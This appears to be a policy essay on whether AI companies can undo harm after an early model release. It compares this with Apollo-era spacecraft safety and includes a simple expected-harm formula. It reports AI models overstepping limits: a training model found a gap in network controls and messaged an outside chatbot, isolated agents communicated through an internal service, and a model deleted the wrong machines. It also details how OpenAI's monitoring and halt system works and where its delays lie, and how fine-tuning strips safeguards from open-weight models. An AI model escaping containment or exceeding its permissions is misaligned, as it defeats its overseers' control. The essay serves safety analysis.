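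OpenAI has good evidence that it applies the lessons of testing quickly for jailbreaks. It reduced the success rate of its best automated attack from 10 per cent to zero, and it says it fixed everything that the four private organisations found before launch. But a quick repair to one jailbreak may leave similar ones open, as the UK institute warned.

The premise is weaker for faults in the model's own behaviour. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the model, but making a persistent model stop when it should is harder. OpenAI said reducing this behaviour was a major focus of research "for future models". People using GPT-5.6 therefore lived with the fault while helping to improve later models.

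Sometimes the right response is to withdraw the model, but revenue makes that harder. Turning off a model breaks the products customers have built on it and sends business to competitors. OpenAI was also considering a stock market listing at a valuation above $1 trillion, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, which would have made a long suspension more costly. Still, a company rarely has to choose between doing nothing and withdrawing the whole model. OpenAI can block a type of request, restrict an account or reserve a dangerous ability for vetted users. Those options make it easier to act early, but they work only if the fault is narrow enough to isolate. If a fault affects the whole model, revenue remains an obstacle to withdrawal unless someone outside the company can order it.

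### OpenAI's reviews since the release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and a board committee oversees the leaders' decision. All three GPT-5.6 models were at the "High" level, where the main safety check came before deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that by August, OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. GPT-5.6 had passed under a later version, but that version was also being rewritten within six weeks of the release.

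The problem became urgent with OpenAI's next model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules already required safeguards during development at that level, so a check just before public release was not enough.

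Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It treated a full safety case as a goal, and acknowledged that an AI developer would struggle to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

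By November, OpenAI had put reviews at two points, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. The safeguards differ by stage:

- During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Training runs without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.
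- During staff use, the company tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely.
- After release, it also has to protect against misuse by a much larger number of people.

This arrangement is better than a single review before release. The review before staff use addresses the kind of danger that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The review before public release can then use evidence from staff use, such as Sol's deletion of the wrong machines. But OpenAI still runs the reviews, and finding such behaviour would not necessarily stop a release. The company knew about Sol's behaviour in June and still released the model.

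### The White House deadlines

The White House has since set deadlines for several developers. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

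As of 5 December, neither deadline had passed, and the companies' models remained in use while officials worked on the standards. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have to begin without knowing the minimum they should check for. Starting early could be sensible if they use the time to learn how each company works and their early findings help improve the standards.

OpenAI defends this approach to regulation on the same grounds as iterative deployment. In its policy paper on cyber defence, it argued that governments should establish agreed safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules later. Waiting for perfect standards would leave the companies with fewer outside checks in the meantime. But the Accord is voluntary, so for now its deadlines are closer to promises than to conditions to be met after release.

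## What can be undone after a flight and after a model release

The Apollo 1 crew were on the ground with workers close by, but nobody could stop the fire before the cabin ruptured. NASA's review board estimated that if the commander had opened the valve that vented the cabin, he would have delayed the rupture by less than a second.

A company that postpones safety work on an AI model usually relies on being able to turn the model off if something goes wrong. That works only if the company can stop the model faster than the harm occurs. Even then, most of the model's effects may remain.

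### Ground, flight, server and download

Mistakes are easy to undo in an empty spacecraft on the ground, because technicians can take it apart. The table starts with a harder case, a spacecraft on the ground with its crew shut inside.

| | Spacecraft on the ground, crew inside | Spacecraft in flight | Model on the developer's computers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone stop its use? | Yes, by ending the test and getting the crew out | Only by bringing the crew home | Yes | The developer can stop offering it, but people keep their copies |
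| How fast? | At least 60 seconds for the Apollo 1 crew to get out | Seconds during launch, days from near the Moon | The same day, for Fable 5 | Never completely |
| Can anyone repair it in place? | Yes, once the crew are out | Sometimes, with what is on board | Often, but trained behaviour is harder to change | Only in new versions, which users can ignore |
| Who is exposed, and did they agree? | Astronauts and pad workers, who agreed to a test that NASA had not classed as hazardous | Astronauts, who accepted the risks of flight | Customers, who accepted the terms, and bystanders, who did not | Anyone a user can affect, mostly without their agreement |
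| What harm can remain? | Deaths and injuries | Deaths and injuries | Completed attacks, stolen data and copied abilities | The same, plus misuse that nobody can end |

NASA could cut a flight short quickly only near its start, when the launch escape system could pull the command module away from the rest of the vehicle on the pad or before it reached orbit. After that, the review board wrote, the crew depended totally on the command module, and a quick exit was useful only in ground tests. The board therefore wanted NASA to restrict combustible material in the cabin as well as give the crew a faster way out. Apollo 13's crew survived only because they had a second spacecraft attached.

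A flight, though, has the advantage of exposing few people and ending on a planned date. A model can keep gaining users while it is on sale.

A model that runs on the developer's own computers is the easiest of the four to repair while in use, because the developer can change it for every customer at once. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change that disrupted one of its models and ChatGPT's search function for 55 minutes. Engineers restored the earlier code, and customers did not have to install anything.

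Safety faults usually take longer to fix than bad code. An engineer can replace bad code with the version that worked the day before, but there may be no earlier version of a model without the same weakness. Anthropic took more than two weeks to restore Fable 5 with a new classifier, although it spent some of that time in talks with the government. It has since said that it will begin putting preliminary fixes in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Faults in a model's trained behaviour, such as GPT-5.6's tendency to do more than users asked, can take even longer to fix.

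### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has published an unusually precise figure for how fast it can stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), it works in four steps:

1. An AI monitor checks the reasoning and actions of the model in a job, and alerts staff or pauses the job if it finds a problem.
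2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default, which stops the models. Researchers also don't have to build a stop function into each program they write. The design is sound and covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models.

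However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and noticing the problem and deciding can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch had failed, which may explain part of the delay.

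Even OpenAI's targets allow far more than 35 seconds. In August, the company said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore run for an hour after the first sign of trouble without anyone missing a target.

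The figure also applies only to research. Customers use a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model down, and 凤凰网 reported no time limit for those procedures. After a release, OpenAI relies partly on investigators who look for misuse that has already happened. Connecting evidence from several accounts helps them find attackers who divide their work between accounts, but by then an attacker may already have what they wanted.

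Even 35 seconds can be a long time for a large job. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents at once to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In 35 seconds, 10,000 agents run for a combined total of about 97 hours.

Finally, the halt only prevents a model from producing more output. It can't recall a message the model has already sent, and it may not stop a program the model has started on somebody else's computer.

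### What remains after a model stops

The clearest lasting effect is a completed attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also exchanged messages through an internal OpenAI service meant for storing software components. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. It published its findings on 26 August, after an investigation with an outside security firm. Stopping the models could prevent further damage, but OpenAI still had to establish what they had already done.

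The victim of a cyberattack can repair some of the damage, for instance by changing passwords and restoring files from backups. But nobody can make a thief forget stolen information, or make someone forget how to make a weapon once a model has taught them.

Another developer can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to the model and trains a second model on the answers. Turning off the first model ends the copying, but the second model keeps what it has learned. The copy may also be less safe, because distillation doesn't copy the original's classifiers and account monitoring, which run on its developer's computers. In mid-2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety. The number of exchanges doesn't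 show how much ability anyone gained, but Anthropic could not take back the answers by closing accounts.

Competitors can distil a model even if its developer has finished all its safety work, so distillation counts against early release only if the unfinished work would have prevented it. If that work is a system for detecting mass copying, each day of early release gives competitors more outputs that they can keep.

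Copied weights are even harder to deal with. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released an open-weight model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because it had not been through a required test for toxic output. Android Authority quoted the developers as saying they had "accidentally missed" the test and were completing it quickly. But 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online. Toxic output is a fairly minor danger, so the mistake probably did little damage. Still, Microsoft could no longer use the test result to decide whether the public got the model.

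Removing a model from one website may not keep it offline for long. After payment companies pressured Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, it banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People had used these models to create sexual images of their subjects without their consent.

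Stopping a model can also harm customers who depend on it. Fable 5's suspension is weak evidence of how much harm this does, because it came only three days after release. Managers may hesitate to stop a model for this reason, which leaves the original fault more time to do damage.

Open weights protect customers from this problem, because someone who runs their own copy can keep using it whatever the developer or a government decides.

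### Whether safeguards survive modification

Users can run an open-weight model without its developer's classifiers and monitoring, so any dependable protection has to be in the weights and withstand deliberate attempts to remove it. One common way to change a model is fine-tuning, or training it further on a relatively small set of new examples.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users have neither the skill nor the desire to remove them, but a determined attacker may have both. Attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, including those of other companies.

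Researchers are trying to build safeguards that would take an attacker almost as much effort to remove as training the model again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this work as promising but not yet reliable. Some methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model appear only to hide it, and researchers have defeated leading methods with very little further training.

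A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment that filtered out text about biological hazards. The filtered model was more than ten times harder to fine-tune for the missing abilities than models with safeguards added after training. An attacker with enough data and computing power might still teach the model those abilities. The developer also has to filter the data before training, long before it decides whether to release the model.

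Developers can at least find out before release how dangerous a modified version would be by fine-tuning their own model for harmful purposes and testing the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this. The test is especially valuable for a model that nobody can recall, because an attacker may use a modified version.

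*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models if their developers offer it as a service. That is a fair warning to companies that sell fine-tuning, but they can inspect the training examples, close a customer's account or stop offering the service. They can't do any of this once someone has downloaded the weights and runs the model on their own computer.

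Encryption might eventually give developers some control over released weights. Under one proposal, a model would run or accept changes only after an authorised decryption step, which would allow something like a recall. Nobody has yet demonstrated this with a model as large as the leading ones.

### A simple model of early release

A short calculation shows why lasting harm matters so much. Suppose a company can release a model now or finish its safety work first. Releasing early is the better choice if:

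b × w > q × (h × t + R)

The letters stand for:

- **b:** the benefit per day of having the model
- **w:** the number of days that early release saves
- **q:** the chance of a serious fault that waiting would have caught
- **h:** the harm per day while people use the faulty model
- **t:** the number of days until use stops
- **R:** the harm that remains after use stops

The left side is the benefit of releasing early, and the right side is the expected extra harm. A fault that the company would have missed anyway doesn't count towards q, because it is no reason to wait.

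Take some invented values: b = 1, w = 30, q = 0.02, h = 50 and t = 4. Early release brings a benefit of 30. The outcome then depends on how much harm remains and how soon use stops:

| Situation | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Use stops after four days and no harm remains (R = 0) | 4 | Release early |
| Use stops after four days, but R = 5,000 | 104 | Wait |
| Use stops after 35 seconds, but R is still 5,000 | 100 | Wait |
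| R = 0, but nobody can stop the use for a year | 365 | Wait |

With these values, reducing the response time from four days to 35 seconds lowers the expected harm only from 104 to 100. A fast halt limits harm that builds up daily, but it does little about harm that is already permanent. In the last case, which resembles an open-weight model, the expected harm exceeds the benefit after 30 days. Real harm might decline over that year as people fixed the weaknesses attackers were exploiting.

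The calculation treats R as fixed, but it often depends on t. If a company stops a model before anyone has copied its abilities or completed an attack, R may be close to zero. WizardLM 2 shows how little time a company can have to do this when it releases open weights. R also includes the harm to customers of losing a model, which tends to grow the longer they have used it.

Nobody can measure q or R precisely, so a company could easily choose numbers that favour the answer it wants. It is more useful to work out how large R would have to be to change the decision, which in the example is 1,300, or 26 days' worth of the ordinary harm. If the company can't show that the lasting harm would be smaller than that, it has no good case for releasing early.

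A company should measure the benefit of early release as the improvement over what customers already have, which may be small if an older model can do most of the same tasks. But early release may also help people defend computer networks or reveal faults that no test would have found, and the company can fairly count both as benefits.

The formula also adds up gains and losses as if they went to the same people. The company and its customers get most of the benefit, while a stranger may suffer the lasting harm. Because the formula uses averages, a small chance of catastrophe counts the same as a certain but modest loss. Many people would reasonably refuse to risk an irreversible catastrophe to avoid a modest loss, particularly if they had no say in the decision.

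### How small risks add up

A company with many unfinished items has to estimate q for all of them together. On the day of the Apollo 1 fire, 56 open changes had no defined relationship to the test requirements. As an invented example, each could have had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a serious fault, independently of the others. Investigators found no link between the open work and the source of ignition.

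The chance of no serious fault would be 0.999 to the power of 56, or about 94.6 per cent, which leaves about a 5.4 per cent chance of at least one. A manager who looked at the items separately could reasonably accept every one and end up with a combined risk of about 1 in 18. If q was 5.4 per cent in the earlier example, the expected harm would be about 11 if none of the harm was lasting, still below the benefit of 30. With R at 5,000, it would be about 280.

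In practice the risks may not be independent. If faults in several items share a cause, such as a careless supplier, they will tend to occur together. The chance of at least one fault is then lower than 5.4 per cent, but any fault that does occur is more likely to be accompanied by others.

The estimates may also share a mistake, because the same people often make all of them. If the true chance for each item were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the combined chance would be about 43 per cent.

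Two items that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Fifty-six items form 1,540 pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 100,000 chance of combining badly, the pairs would add about 1.5 percentage points to the total. Apollo's contractors had to check for such combinations after the fire. An AI company can create one if it postpones improving a classifier because it expects its monitoring to catch whatever gets through, and then postpones part of the monitoring because it expects the classifier to block most attacks.
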